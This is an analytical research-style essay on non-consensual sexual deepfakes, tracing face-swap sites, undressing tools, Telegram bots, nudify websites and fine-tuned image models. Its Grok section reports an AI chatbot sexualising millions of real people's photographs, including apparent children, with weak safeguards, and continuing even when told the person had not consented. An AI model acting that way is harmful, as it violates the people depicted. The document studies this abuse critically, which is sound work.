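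Moderators did little to enforce the rule. Han and colleagues found that 271 of the 1,942 people, or 14%, fell far below the thresholds, including 29 with no online presence that the researchers could find. This figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because more than 40% of the people on the site appeared in only one video, and a study of those who appeared most often would have left out nearly all of them. It could be too high if some victims deleted their accounts after the abuse.

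People who fell below the thresholds were not necessarily private individuals. Those with few followers included 38 Guatemalan newscasters, who appeared in more than 300 videos. They were little known outside their country, but newscasters spend hours facing a camera in good light, so the available footage would explain the choice of these women better than fame would. They are the site's best evidence for the data hypothesis, though two users with a declared interest in Latin American targets posted all of the videos.

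Requests show what people wanted before the site's moderators intervened. In a sample of 263 paid requests, Han and colleagues found eight for people the requester said were not celebrities. One was for a girl the buyer liked and another was for the buyer's partner. Moderators removed neither request, and sellers replied to both. The second buyer reported getting the video within a week after supplying "just a few photos". The eight requests are only 3% of the sample, but the true share may be higher, because about 20 others didn't name their target and buyers with something to hide could write to a seller privately.

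### Data as a cost

Scarce data seems to have affected whom people targeted, but more by making private people harder to fake than by making it impossible. Members of MrDeepFakes shared "facesets", collections of face pictures ready for training. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) examined the site's celebrity faceset section between 2018 and 2021 and found 455 people in it, all public figures. Someone who wanted to fake one of these people could often skip the most tedious part of the work.

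For anyone else, the attacker had to collect, sort and clean the pictures. Han and colleagues counted 326 threads that asked other members to build a new faceset, and only 8% received a link to one. In the attacker's calculation, $c_{\text{data}}$ was close to zero for a popular actress and perhaps several evenings' work for a classmate. An obsessed ex-boyfriend might not mind the work, but someone merely curious might give up. A tool that needs one photograph removes this difference between the actress and the classmate, so it could greatly increase the number of private victims, even though the old requirement never fully protected them.

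Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 synthetic sexual images and videos from a 4chan board over 41 days in early 2026. Non-celebrities were the subjects of 55.8%. They compare this with 4.7% in earlier studies and conclude that the abuse has moved from public figures to ordinary people.

The rise is probably real, but its measured size is unreliable. Han and colleagues put the share of people below the celebrity thresholds at 14%. The lower figure of 4.7% may come from a different number in their paper, the share of targets who were not women. The two sites also differ, since the 4chan board has no rule about targets and consists largely of requests, while MrDeepFakes had a celebrity rule and consisted largely of finished videos. Cui and colleagues also define celebrities differently, counting anyone with more than 10,000 followers, a tenth of what MrDeepFakes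 required on Instagram.

A comparison within one site would avoid most of these problems, but MrDeepFakes closed in May 2025 after losing a service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found that activity on three other sites did not fall afterwards. One of those sites has a deepfake section with more than 12,000 contributors, over six times as many as MrDeepFakes had. Like MrDeepFakes, it accepts only targets who meet its tests of notoriety.

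## Undressing tools, which need one photograph

An *undressing tool* takes a photograph of a clothed person and returns a fake nude of that person. DeepNude, the program that made such tools notorious, appeared in June 2019 and needed one photograph. At the time, Deeptrace was counting face-swap videos and finding almost nobody but entertainers in them. If the data requirement determines who becomes a target, private people should make up a far larger share of the victims of undressing tools than of face swaps.

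### Why one photograph is enough

An undressing tool keeps the face, hair, pose and background of the original photograph and replaces only the clothed part. Unlike a face-swap program, it never draws the target's face from a new angle, so it doesn't need other photographs to learn what the target looks like.

Even 250 ordinary photographs of someone don't show what is under their clothes, so the software invents this part from what it learned about other people. Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli explain in *Automating Image Abuse* (2020) that a model trained once on pictures of clothed and naked women can process photographs of new women indefinitely, with no further fine-tuning. (Their company, Sensity, was formerly called Deeptrace.) In training, the model learns how the visible parts of a picture, such as posture and lighting, relate to the parts it will have to fill in. It then uses these relationships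 to produce something plausible from a new photograph.

Undressing tools need only one photograph because the task requires so little information about the woman in it. Hardly any viewer could compare the invented body with her real one, so the result only has to look plausible, and more photographs of her would add little. In the summer of 2019, good face swaps still took hundreds of pictures, and someone who tracked only that figure would have missed that one photograph had become enough for a fake sexual image. The useful warning sign is the least data that *any* tool needs to cause a given kind of harm.

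Because an undressing service does the slow training once, in advance, it also spends only seconds or minutes on each picture. In Herley's terms, this made producing the fakes scalable.

Video later came to need only one photograph too. Recent models can turn a photograph into a short clip by taking the person's appearance from it and adding movement learned from other people's videos. Of the items that Cui and colleagues collected from 4chan in early 2026, 34% were videos, mostly five to eight seconds long. In about three years, the requirement for a few seconds of video fell from the thousands of images that MrDeepFakes guides recommended in 2023 to one, though a longer video may still take more.

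### From DeepNude to a free bot

DeepNude's makers released it for Windows and Linux on 23 June 2019. Within five days their website had more than 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads. They took it down on 28 June after an article in VICE caused an outcry, and they announced that nobody else would get the technology, according to MIT Technology Review's *A deepfake bot is being used to “undress” underage girls* (2020). But thousands of people already had copies. Programmers reverse-engineered the software and posted enhanced versions online, and on 19 July the makers sold the licence to an anonymous buyer for $30,000.

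By then a successor was already running on the messaging app Telegram. This bot, an account that software operates, opened on 11 July, 13 days after DeepNude's withdrawal. Ajder and colleagues think it probably ran an open-source version of DeepNude. It worked only on pictures of women. A user messaged it a photograph and soon received the fake. The operators' servers did the computing, so a phone was enough. The service was free, but users could pay about $1.50 for credits that removed the watermark and let them skip the queue.

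By the end of July 2020, members had posted 104,852 of these images in two public channels. This figure counts pictures, and some women may appear in several, though Sensity's summary gives it as the number of women targeted. It also excludes images that users kept private. BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea* reports that users had uploaded photographs of more than 680,000 women, which would mean that only about 15% of the images became public. Even that share may be unusually high, because the operators gave users tokens when other members liked their pictures.

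The abuse grew quickly that year, although the tool needed one photograph throughout. The bot's main channel grew from nothing to 45,615 members, many of whom had seen advertisements on the Russian social network VK. Sensity's count for one of the image-sharing channels rose from 993 in October 2019 to 24,168 in July 2020.

### Whom the bot's users had in mind

On 23 July 2019, 12 days after the bot opened, a poll on whom users wanted to undress appeared in its main channel. When Sensity examined it a year later, 70% of the answers were for private individuals and 16% for celebrities. According to the Miami Herald's *Fake nude photos of thousands of real women are circulating online*, 63% of users chose women they knew in real life.

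Giorgio Patrini, Sensity's chief executive, told BuzzFeed News that the bot's need for only one image was "really a reason why so many private individuals are attacked", since a single Facebook profile picture was enough. This is the data hypothesis in one sentence, from someone who had studied both kinds of tool. The figures from that summer could hardly differ more, but so do the circumstances:

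| | Face-swap videos | Telegram bot |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of the target | About 250 for a typical service | One |
| Waiting time | Two days at one service | Minutes |
| Price | About $20 from makers who took requests | Free with a watermark |
| Skill and equipment | Some programming and a powerful computer, or a maker to hire | A phone |
| How researchers identified targets | Names attached to public videos, looked up in a database of notable people | Users' answers to a poll |
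| Targets | 99% entertainers | 70% private individuals, 16% celebrities |

With so many differences, the comparison can't show how much of the contrast comes from the data requirement. Patrini gave The Verge another explanation, that earlier tools required powerful hardware and a programmer with some knowledge of computer vision, while the bot required neither. *Automating Image Abuse* also emphasizes the free and simple phone interface.

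The poll recorded only what people said they were interested in, and only from those who chose to answer. A companion poll about where users lived, posted the same day, drew more than 7,200 answers. BuzzFeed News attributes the poll about interests to Sensity, but the bot's operators more likely posted it, since it appeared in the bot's own channel less than two weeks after the launch. Ajder and colleagues looked through the shared images and found that most seemed to come from social media pages or private messages, which fits the poll's results. But they published no count, and MIT Technology Review reports that they could identify only a handful of the women.

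The bot also attracted a different kind of user. People who wanted a fake of a film star could already choose from thousands of videos that others had made, so those who uploaded a photograph to the bot were more likely to want a fake of someone else. The share of celebrities among its targets would therefore have been lower than in Deeptrace's census even if both tools had needed the same data.

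If the free phone bot had needed 250 photographs of each woman, users would have had to find and upload 170 million pictures to target 680,000 women, or nearly 1,700 for each of the roughly 101,000 members of the bot's channels. Some would have collected enough pictures of one woman, as the man with 491 photographs did, but few would have done it for six or seven, the average per member. The low requirement was therefore probably necessary for abuse on this scale. It was probably not enough by itself, because a program that needed one photograph and an afternoon of technical work would also have put many of these people off. So Patrini's claim plausibly explains how many private women the users targeted. It is a weaker explanation of why they preferred private women, since people were already asking for face swaps of classmates and ex-girlfriends in January 2018.

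### Growth with the requirement unchanged

By October 2024, news reports collected in the OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024) estimated that four million people were using such bots on Telegram, about 40 times the membership of the 2020 bot's channels. The business had also spread to ordinary websites. In *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) examined 20 popular sites in July 2024. They uploaded no pictures, for ethical reasons, so their findings concern what the sites advertised. All 20 offered to turn an uploaded photograph into a nude image of the person in it, and nine also offered to show the person in sexual acts.

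Nineteen of the sites specialised in women. Ten had terms of service that required the consent of the person in the photograph, and seven of these also stated this requirement before generating an image or when checking the user's age. Only seven required that person to be an adult, and they stated this only in their terms. Two used phrases such as "your girlfriend" in their marketing. Unlike MrDeepFakes, these sites have little reason to reject photographs of private individuals, since they earn money from uploads and don't need famous faces to attract viewers.

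*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), an audit by the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found 181 sites in March 2026 where users could upload pictures of real people and get sexual images or videos back. Together the sites averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month, although someone who used three sites was probably counted three times. Most offered a few free images, and some charged as little as $1 for each additional one. Of the 163 sites that seemed accessible from Britain, two checked that users were adults.

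Traffic appears to have grown fast. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, an earlier study by ISD, reported almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025. The ten busiest sites in the new audit had about 54 million visits a month between December 2025 and February 2026. Some of this increase may come from a broader search, because the 2026 list includes face-swap and general editing sites that lacked safeguards. People also visit those sites for other reasons.

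A falling photograph count can't explain the growth, whatever its true rate, because the count had already reached one in 2019. The pictures became more realistic, so the data required for a *convincing* image may have kept falling for a while. ISD notes that some sites advertise more realistic results from certain kinds of photograph. A person with one public picture might therefore be vulnerable to a crude fake but not yet to a good one. Price, advertising and ease of use are more obvious causes of the growth. The ten busiest sites received 1.8 million visits from YouTube alone in three months.

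### The targets on one 4chan board

Commercial services do not publish lists of the people in their customers' photographs, and the closest substitute is the forums where people post requests. Cui and colleagues' study of one such forum is therefore valuable, although its comparison with earlier studies is doubtful. They collected 3,661 threads from 4chan's Adult Requests board, posted between 27 January and 8 March 2026, with 49,874 images and videos. Software removed the pictures that were not sexual, and two other programs checked the rest for signs that AI had generated or altered them. After checking 200 videos by hand and finding that over 98% were synthetic, they counted all 8,203 videos as synthetic. An AI model then classified each item by whether it showed a celebrity, and a second model checked each celebrity label before it was accepted.

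| | Celebrities | Non-celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Images (15,902) | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Videos (8,203) | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| All items (24,105) | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Requests (16,876) | 25.2% | 74.8% |

The celebrity check was right for 88 of 100 test images. Its mistakes could matter for the finished pictures, because the 55.8% share of non-celebrities is close to half. The check probably missed celebrities more often than it mislabeled other people as celebrities, since a little-known influencer is easy to overlook and the second model could only remove a celebrity label. If every mistake was a missed celebrity, the true share of non-celebrities would be about 44% for the finished pictures and about 63% for the requests. We can therefore be fairly confident that most requests were for non-celebrities, but less confident that most finished pictures were. "Non-celebrity" also includes some people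 with a modest public profile, because the celebrity threshold was 10,000 followers.

Counting items instead of people has the opposite effect. The celebrity items showed 2,700 people, about four items each, and the ten most popular people appeared in 16% of those items. Cui and colleagues say the non-celebrity items were spread across far more people, each appearing in only a few. The non-celebrity share of people was therefore probably higher than 56%.

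A few suppliers also influenced the mix. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named accounts that had each posted at least five items and together produced a fifth of the material. The most prolific posted 780 items, and requests surged whenever that user opened a new thread. Some suppliers wanted to know the woman's name and how the requester knew her, and some accepted requests only for people who were not famous. That restriction is the reverse of the rule on MrDeepFakes, and it distorts the evidence in the other direction.

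A comparison within the board gives the best evidence on whether private people became targets because one photograph was enough. Members could make images with add-ons trained on a particular person, which take about 20 photographs and mostly exist for celebrities, or use methods that need only one. A family of image models with many such add-ons produced 36.4% of the celebrity images but 18.2% of the non-celebrity images. Videos, which members could generate from a single photograph, showed non-celebrities more often than images did, but only by seven percentage points, and the celebrity check may have worked less well on video. The users, site rules and weeks were the same throughout, so they can't explain the pattern.

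Another 4chan community seems to provide a sharper contrast. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied 282,154 posts from June to November 2025 in a long-running thread where members shared models and add-ons and taught each other to use them. Their software labelled 6,098 posts as requests targeting celebrities and 190 as requests targeting private people. Private people were the targets in 3% of these labelled requests, against 75% on the Adult Requests board, as the data hypothesis predicts for a community whose tools need more pictures. But much of the difference could come from the method, because Medeiros and colleagues analysed only text. A request for a celebrity often includes a name, while a request for a classmate may consist of a photograph and the word "nudify". More than 17,000 posts were requests for a fake, so most of them probably have no label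 for the type of target.

A falling data requirement should also bring in attackers who barely know their targets. Bellingcat (2023) found users of one image-generation site making sexual images of a schoolteacher, a wife's friend and an ex-girlfriend. ISD's sample of 109,972 posts from late 2025 and early 2026 includes requests for pictures of sisters, cousins and a teacher whom the poster wanted to get fired. It also contains 45 posts that mention "my girlfriend" and 30 that mention "my ex", people of whom the poster may have had hundreds of photographs. Without comparable figures from the years of face swaps, it's impossible to tell whether distant acquaintances now make up a larger share of the attackers.

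### How many people are affected

Surveys can reach victims whose pictures never appeared on a public forum. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, questioned 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 across the United States in September and October 2024. In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 6% of those aged 13 to 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 10% said they personally knew a victim. About 770 respondents were in this age group, so chance could move the 6% by almost two points either way.

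UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, published a larger estimate in February 2026, based on a study with INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT. In 11 countries, at least 1.2 million children said that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. This total must be a projection from a sample. In some of the countries, the rate was one child in 25. Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026) reports that rate as if it applied to all 11 together, which would overstate the problem in countries with lower rates.

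These numbers could be too low or too high. Many victims never learn that a picture exists, as was probably true of most of the women whose photographs went to the Telegram bot. But when few people have had an experience, careless or joking answers can make up much of the "yes" total. If 2% of respondents ticked the box without meaning it, a third of Thorn's 6% would be false. Some children may also have counted crude edits made without AI.

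Evidence about adults is thinner. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a multinational study, treats creating intimate images without consent as a separate form of abuse, alongside taking them, sharing them and threatening to share them. It reviewed earlier research and found only three studies that had asked about secretly taken images. Their rates ranged from 10.7% to 33.2%, which shows how much a study's method can affect its results. Since rates vary that much for an older and simpler offence, a difference of a few points between two surveys on synthetic images means little.

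Even so, the surveys show that private victims far outnumber famous ones, which is unclear from the forums alone. MrDeepFakes held videos of about 3,800 people in late 2023. UNICEF's estimate of child victims in a single year is more than 300 times as large, and very few of those children can be celebrities. Private victims would still be the large majority if the estimate were ten times too high.

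The surveys are less useful for dating the change. In 2023, 11% of the 1,040 children aged 9 to 17 whom Thorn surveyed believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nude images of other children, according to Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes and Young People*. That question was about who made the images, so the answers can't be compared with the 2024 rate of victims. Thorn's newest survey, *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), questioned 1,003 children aged 9 to 17 in November 2025 and added questions on deepfake nudes. It found that nearly half of teenagers had experienced some kind of sexual interaction online, but that figure combines deepfakes with other experiences, such as sharing nude pictures.

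Anyone who relied on counts of known cases would have badly underestimated the harm. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims. UNICEF's estimate is 2,000 times higher, even though it covers fewer countries and a shorter period.

The warning time for undressing tools therefore depends on what counts as measurable harm. DeepNude appeared on 23 June 2019. The free bot followed 18 days later, and by October its users were filling a public channel with pictures. Sensity published its count 16 months after DeepNude's release, and more than five years passed before Thorn asked teenagers whether they were victims. During most of that apparent warning time, the abuse was already happening and nobody was measuring it. Lawmakers and platforms that began preparing at DeepNude's release would have had between three weeks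 and four months.

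## Grok in 2025 and 2026, when abuse spread with no change in the data needed

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Grok has its own account on X. When a user mentioned that account under somebody's photograph and asked for a change, it posted the altered picture in the thread for everyone to see. Around New Year 2026, users did this to sexualise pictures of women and girls, and the images ran into the millions. A fake sexual image had needed only one photograph since DeepNude appeared in 2019, so a falling data requirement can't explain why the abuse surged six and a half years later.

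### What happened on X

Users were asking Grok to undress women by May 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported on the practice (cited in Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). In August, xAI added a "spicy" mode for adult content to Grok's own website. Requests to Grok's account on X then escalated throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the Paris non-profit AI Forensics.

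Holyrood dates the launch of X's image-editing feature to 29 December. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

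X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't cover Grok's app or website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found such images still on xAI's platform.

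Regulators reacted within days but took much longer to reach decisions. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. Britain's Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom determined in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so it could pursue only X. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and was still gathering evidence for a possible provisional finding.

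The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not decided its case by early December 2026, when an EU ban on nudification tools took effect.

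### How many images, and how many of children

Three groups sampled the images independently. Conger and colleagues sampled them for The New York Times, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published its own estimate the same day. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) had already examined a slightly earlier period for AI Forensics.

| | Sample | Sexualised share | Estimated total |
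|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, which two AI models sorted and people spot-checked | At least 41% (women only) | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 images drawn at random from 29 December to 8 January, sorted with AI and manual review | 65% (men, women and children) | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, which an AI model sorted, with 100 checked by hand | 53% in minimal attire, 81% of them women | None given |

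These results are more consistent than they seem. Bouchaud's figures imply that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found. CCDH's share is higher partly because CCDH also counted men and children.

Grok's account posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or about 200,000 a day. Users of the 2019 Telegram bot took about a year to post half as many in its public channels as Grok posted in a day. Most of Grok's images were milder, though, typically showing swimwear or underwear rather than full nudity.

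The totals count images, and nobody seems to have counted the women in them. The totals also don't show how many images were made without consent. According to Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the requests. Some people, apparently including Musk, asked for pictures of themselves.

The figure for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports an extrapolated total of 23,338. With only 101 cases, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone, before allowing for mistakes about age. Vergnolle's "at least 23,000" is therefore a middle estimate presented as a minimum.

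Bouchaud's sample points to a lower number. An AI model judged that 2% of the images showed someone aged 18 or younger. A manual check of those images found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, but most of the people in the group were not dressed that way. The same rate across 4.6 million images would give about 7,000. This could be too low, because the check covered only people the model had judged to be young, and CCDH also counted sexual poses. The true total was probably between several thousand and a few tens of thousands. On 15 January, 29 of CCDH's 101 images were still publicly accessible in posts on X.

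### Whose pictures they were

Bouchaud found that 6% of the images showed a public figure whom the AI model could identify. The most frequent were Donald Trump, Musk and four footballers, so many of these images were probably not sexual. Even if all of them were sexual, public figures would make up at most 11% of the people shown in minimal attire, or 23% if the model had missed half of the public figures. The rest were probably ordinary users and minor influencers, as Bouchaud concludes, though the method can't distinguish between the two.

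Famous women were among the targets. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* lists Taylor Swift, Selena Gomez and Sweden's deputy prime minister among the people in CCDH's sample. It also describes a selfie a child took before school, which somebody altered with Grok.

Most requests came from people replying to somebody else. In Bouchaud's separate sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, about 93% were replies to another user's post. The original report says that at least a quarter of the 50,000 requested images and many of the others asked questions, although AI Forensics' later brief describes them all as image requests. The 93% therefore doesn't apply directly to image requests, but if exactly a quarter of the posts requested images, at least 72% of those requests were replies. The person who posted a photograph wasn't always the person in it. Fans share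 pictures of singers, for example.

In one thread Bouchaud describes, a teenager posted a photograph of herself and asked Grok for something harmless, and other users then replied with sexual and degrading requests about the same photograph. An author described a similar experience to the news agency AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily. The first edits changed her hair or makeup, and later ones were sexual. She saw many of them because Grok's account posted them automatically among the comments on her page.

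Men were targets as well. *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), collected 1,625 abusive requests from a single hour on 7 January, of which 72% concerned women. Nearly all the requests about women were sexual, compared with 66% of those about men, which more often aimed to ridicule. CIR searched by keyword, so its sample is better evidence of how requests about men and women differed than of how common abuse was among all requests.

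### What had changed by New Year's Eve

Free undressing tools had existed since 2019, so price doesn't explain the surge, but it may help explain the decline. Verified users made 22% of the images before X introduced the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users kept making images at the same rate, the paywall cut output by 78%. Paying also left a record, as CIR points out, so some users may have stopped for fear of being traced rather than because of the cost.

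Grok's place inside X made abuse much easier. Someone who uses an undressing website has to find the site, save a photograph and upload it. On X, the photograph was already in the thread and the user only had to write a sentence beneath it. The data requirement stayed at one photograph, but collecting it took almost no effort. Users also didn't need to find a willing helper, as they did on 4chan's Adult Requests board, where Cui and colleagues could match only 22.6% of requests to a response. X also had more than 500 million users, many of whom had presumably never looked for an undressing tool.

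Grok's placement inside X can explain the scale of the abuse. It doesn't explain why the number of images jumped at the end of December, since Grok had been inside X since at least May.

The company's safeguards fit the timing better than data requirements do. Fortune (2026) reports that late that month, Grok apparently began granting many requests to alter other people's pictures, though the reason was unclear (Irish Examiner, *Global outrage over Grok AI images on X*, 2026). Users didn't need any tricks to get Grok to comply, according to AI Forensics. More than half of the requests in CIR's sample contained similar or repeated wording whose only purpose was to undress or degrade someone, so even a simple filter could have stopped many of them. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

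Abuse on X also seems to have fallen steeply after safeguards were added, although the tool needed as much data as before. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half to below 10% by 13 or 14 January. The safeguards probably explain this change, since a paywall reduces the number of images but would not obviously change what they show. If the paywall cut output to 22% and the sexualised share fell from 53% to 10%, the number of sexualised images would have dropped to about 4% of its earlier level. This is a rough calculation, since interest may have been fading anyway and some users may have moved to Grok's website.

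The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that, despite its safeguards, Grok still generated sexualised images when users said the person had not consented.

Other companies' chatbots could also edit a single photograph. Ding and colleagues cite reporting by WIRED that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to put women in bikinis. CIR says that ChatGPT and Google's image editor, which had stronger safeguards, were "far less visibly abused at scale". Those services show the result only to the person who asked for it, so abuse on them would be harder for others to see.

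Public posting probably made the abuse on X more attractive and helped it spread. A harasser could be fairly sure that the woman and her followers would see the picture, and everyone else in the thread learned that the tool worked. CIR found dozens of nearly identical requests that users seemed to have copied from one another. Musk's own picture then advertised the feature to his followers. The abuse continued even though acting in public should have made punishment more likely, and even though Musk warned on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Four days after his warning, CIR found more than 1,600 abusive requests in one hour.

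There is little evidence that better image quality caused the surge. Nobody seems to have compared the realism of Grok's pictures before and after 29 December, so the new feature may have made them somewhat more realistic. But rival chatbots also produced realistic edits, and specialised sites already offered more explicit ones. So the most likely triggers are weaker safeguards and sudden publicity. It is hard to say how much each contributed because they arrived within days of each other.

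### If Grok had needed twenty photographs

The spread of abuse through Grok almost certainly depended on the low data requirement, as the Telegram bot's growth probably did. A post usually contains one picture or a few. If Grok had needed 20, a user would have had to leave the thread and search for more, and millions of images in nine days would have been very unlikely.

But X met this condition from the day Grok could edit a photograph. Someone tracking only the data requirement would have had no reason to expect a surge in the last week of 2025 rather than in any other week.

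The data requirement is a better predictor of who would be targeted. When one photograph is enough, most of the people at risk are not famous, and neither were most of the people in Grok's images. But Grok's placement predicts the same result, because users picked people they came across. On the 4chan board, where members could also work from one photograph, celebrities made up a much larger share of the finished material. Part of the difference is due to the low follower threshold used to count someone as a celebrity there, but the setting probably mattered too.

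xAI could have drawn a more specific warning from the low data requirement. If one photograph is enough for abuse, a company that lets strangers edit each other's pictures puts every user who has posted one at risk, unless its filters work. xAI could have seen this without forecasting future technology, and X's annual risk reports were an obvious place to consider it.

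## Image models fine-tuned on about twenty photographs of one person

An image generator fine-tuned on about 20 photographs of a person can draw that person in any setting a user describes. A good face swap took far more photographs, while undressing tools and Grok needed only one. Many private people have 20 photographs online, yet the most popular fine-tuned models that people share mostly depict entertainers rather than a broad mix of the population. This suggests that the data requirement doesn't decide who becomes a target.

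### How twenty photographs became enough

A text-to-image model learns from a huge collection of captioned pictures. It can draw a famous actress by name because her name appears beside her face many times in that collection, but it can't draw someone whose name rarely or never appears there. In August 2022, two research groups published ways to add a new subject to such a model.

*Textual inversion* adds a new word to the generator's vocabulary and leaves the rest of the generator unchanged. The generator represents each word as a list of numbers, so the method searches for a list that makes it reproduce a few sample pictures. A user can then put the new word into any description. The likeness is often loose because the method only combines things the generator could already draw. *DreamBooth*, which Google researchers helped develop, fine-tunes the generator itself on the samples, pairing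 them with a rare word and a category such as "dog". It also trains on pictures of dogs that the original generator drew, so that the fine-tuned generator doesn't make every dog look like the dog in the samples.

Both groups worked with three to five pictures, mostly of objects and pets. DreamBooth gave closer likenesses, but it had to adjust around a billion parameters and produced a complete copy of the generator for each subject.

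*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, avoids most of that work. Microsoft researchers introduced it for language models in 2021, and hobbyists soon applied it to image generators. It freezes the original network and trains small matrices (grids of numbers) that it adds to the existing ones. If $W$ is one of the original matrices, the adapted version is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. Suppose $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. If $B$ has only eight columns and $A$ only eight rows, their product is still a full-sized matrix, but training has to set just 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The product can make only a limited kind of change to $W$. This is often enough, because the frozen network can already draw faces, clothes and light, and the new matrices only have to supply what is particular to one face. Having fewer numbers to adjust may also make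 the network less likely to memorise the 20 photographs, backgrounds included.

The trained matrices form an *adapter*, a small file that works only with the original generator. The add-ons that members of 4chan's Adult Requests board used for celebrities were adapters.

LoRA mainly reduced the computing and storage needed to fine-tune a model, not the number of photographs. Hobbyists could therefore train a model of a person at home (one tutorial promised to do it in 15 minutes) and easily share it. Pretraining had already greatly reduced the data needed. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that many people who shared models reported using as few as 20 pictures of a person, and that some of the most popular models used about 200. These figures are higher than the three to five in the 2022 research, probably because people expect a closer likeness of a face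 than of a backpack.

From about 2023, researchers also connected identity encoders to image generators. The encoder converts a single photograph into numbers, which extra layers in the generator use along with the written description. Developers train those layers once, on pictures of many people. One photograph doesn't show how someone looks from other angles or with other expressions, so the generator may get those wrong. Tests on voices and talking heads suggest that fine-tuning on 20 photographs would still give a closer likeness.

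Cui and colleagues found that a single family of video models produced 61% of the celebrity videos on the Adult Requests board and 71% of the others. The gap between celebrities and other people was much wider for still images, where adapters of celebrities were plentiful. The videos suggest that the tools used for the two groups become more similar when one picture is enough for everyone.

### The models people shared on Civitai

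Civitai, a site for sharing image models, opened in November 2022. By December 2024 it held 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads, according to Hawkins and colleagues. Four fifths of these models were LoRA adapters. The researchers also labelled 2,083 models of identifiable people on Civitai and Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, of which 96% depicted women. This sample left out Civitai models with fewer than 250 downloads, where models of little-known people would tend to be.

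Hawkins and colleagues looked up the people in the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models:

| Occupation | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television | 46 | 585,740 |
| Music | 25 | 427,616 |
| Adult entertainment | 14 | 184,266 |
| Internet personality | 13 | 144,416 |
| Other (mixed groups) | 2 | 90,355 |

These 100 models account for only about a tenth of the downloads. The rest went to more than 34,000 others, which averaged about 390 downloads each, and much less is known about the people in them. Between 3% and 7% of all the "Celebrity" models had a tag for Instagram, TikTok, Twitch or YouTube, depending on how much those tags overlap. One of the people tagged "Instagram" had fewer than 10,000 followers. Hawkins and colleagues mention such users in the plural in their summary but describe only this one, so it's unclear how common such users were.

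Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, tried to identify the people in all 33,804 adapters that carried Civitai's "person of interest" flag. They extracted names from the files and asked three language models who each person was. They kept a person only if at least two of the models agreed on the name and country, and all three agreed on the gender. This left 8,243 people. Actor was the most common occupation, and adult performer was second among the women. Wagner and Cetinic acknowledge that the method can identify only people with a public record. Deeptrace's 2019 census had the same limit.

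People who aren't famous can have enough pictures online to fine-tune a model on. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 16 models of particular social media creators that the models' makers said they had trained on the creators' own posts. A creator with a few thousand followers may easily have posted hundreds of pictures.

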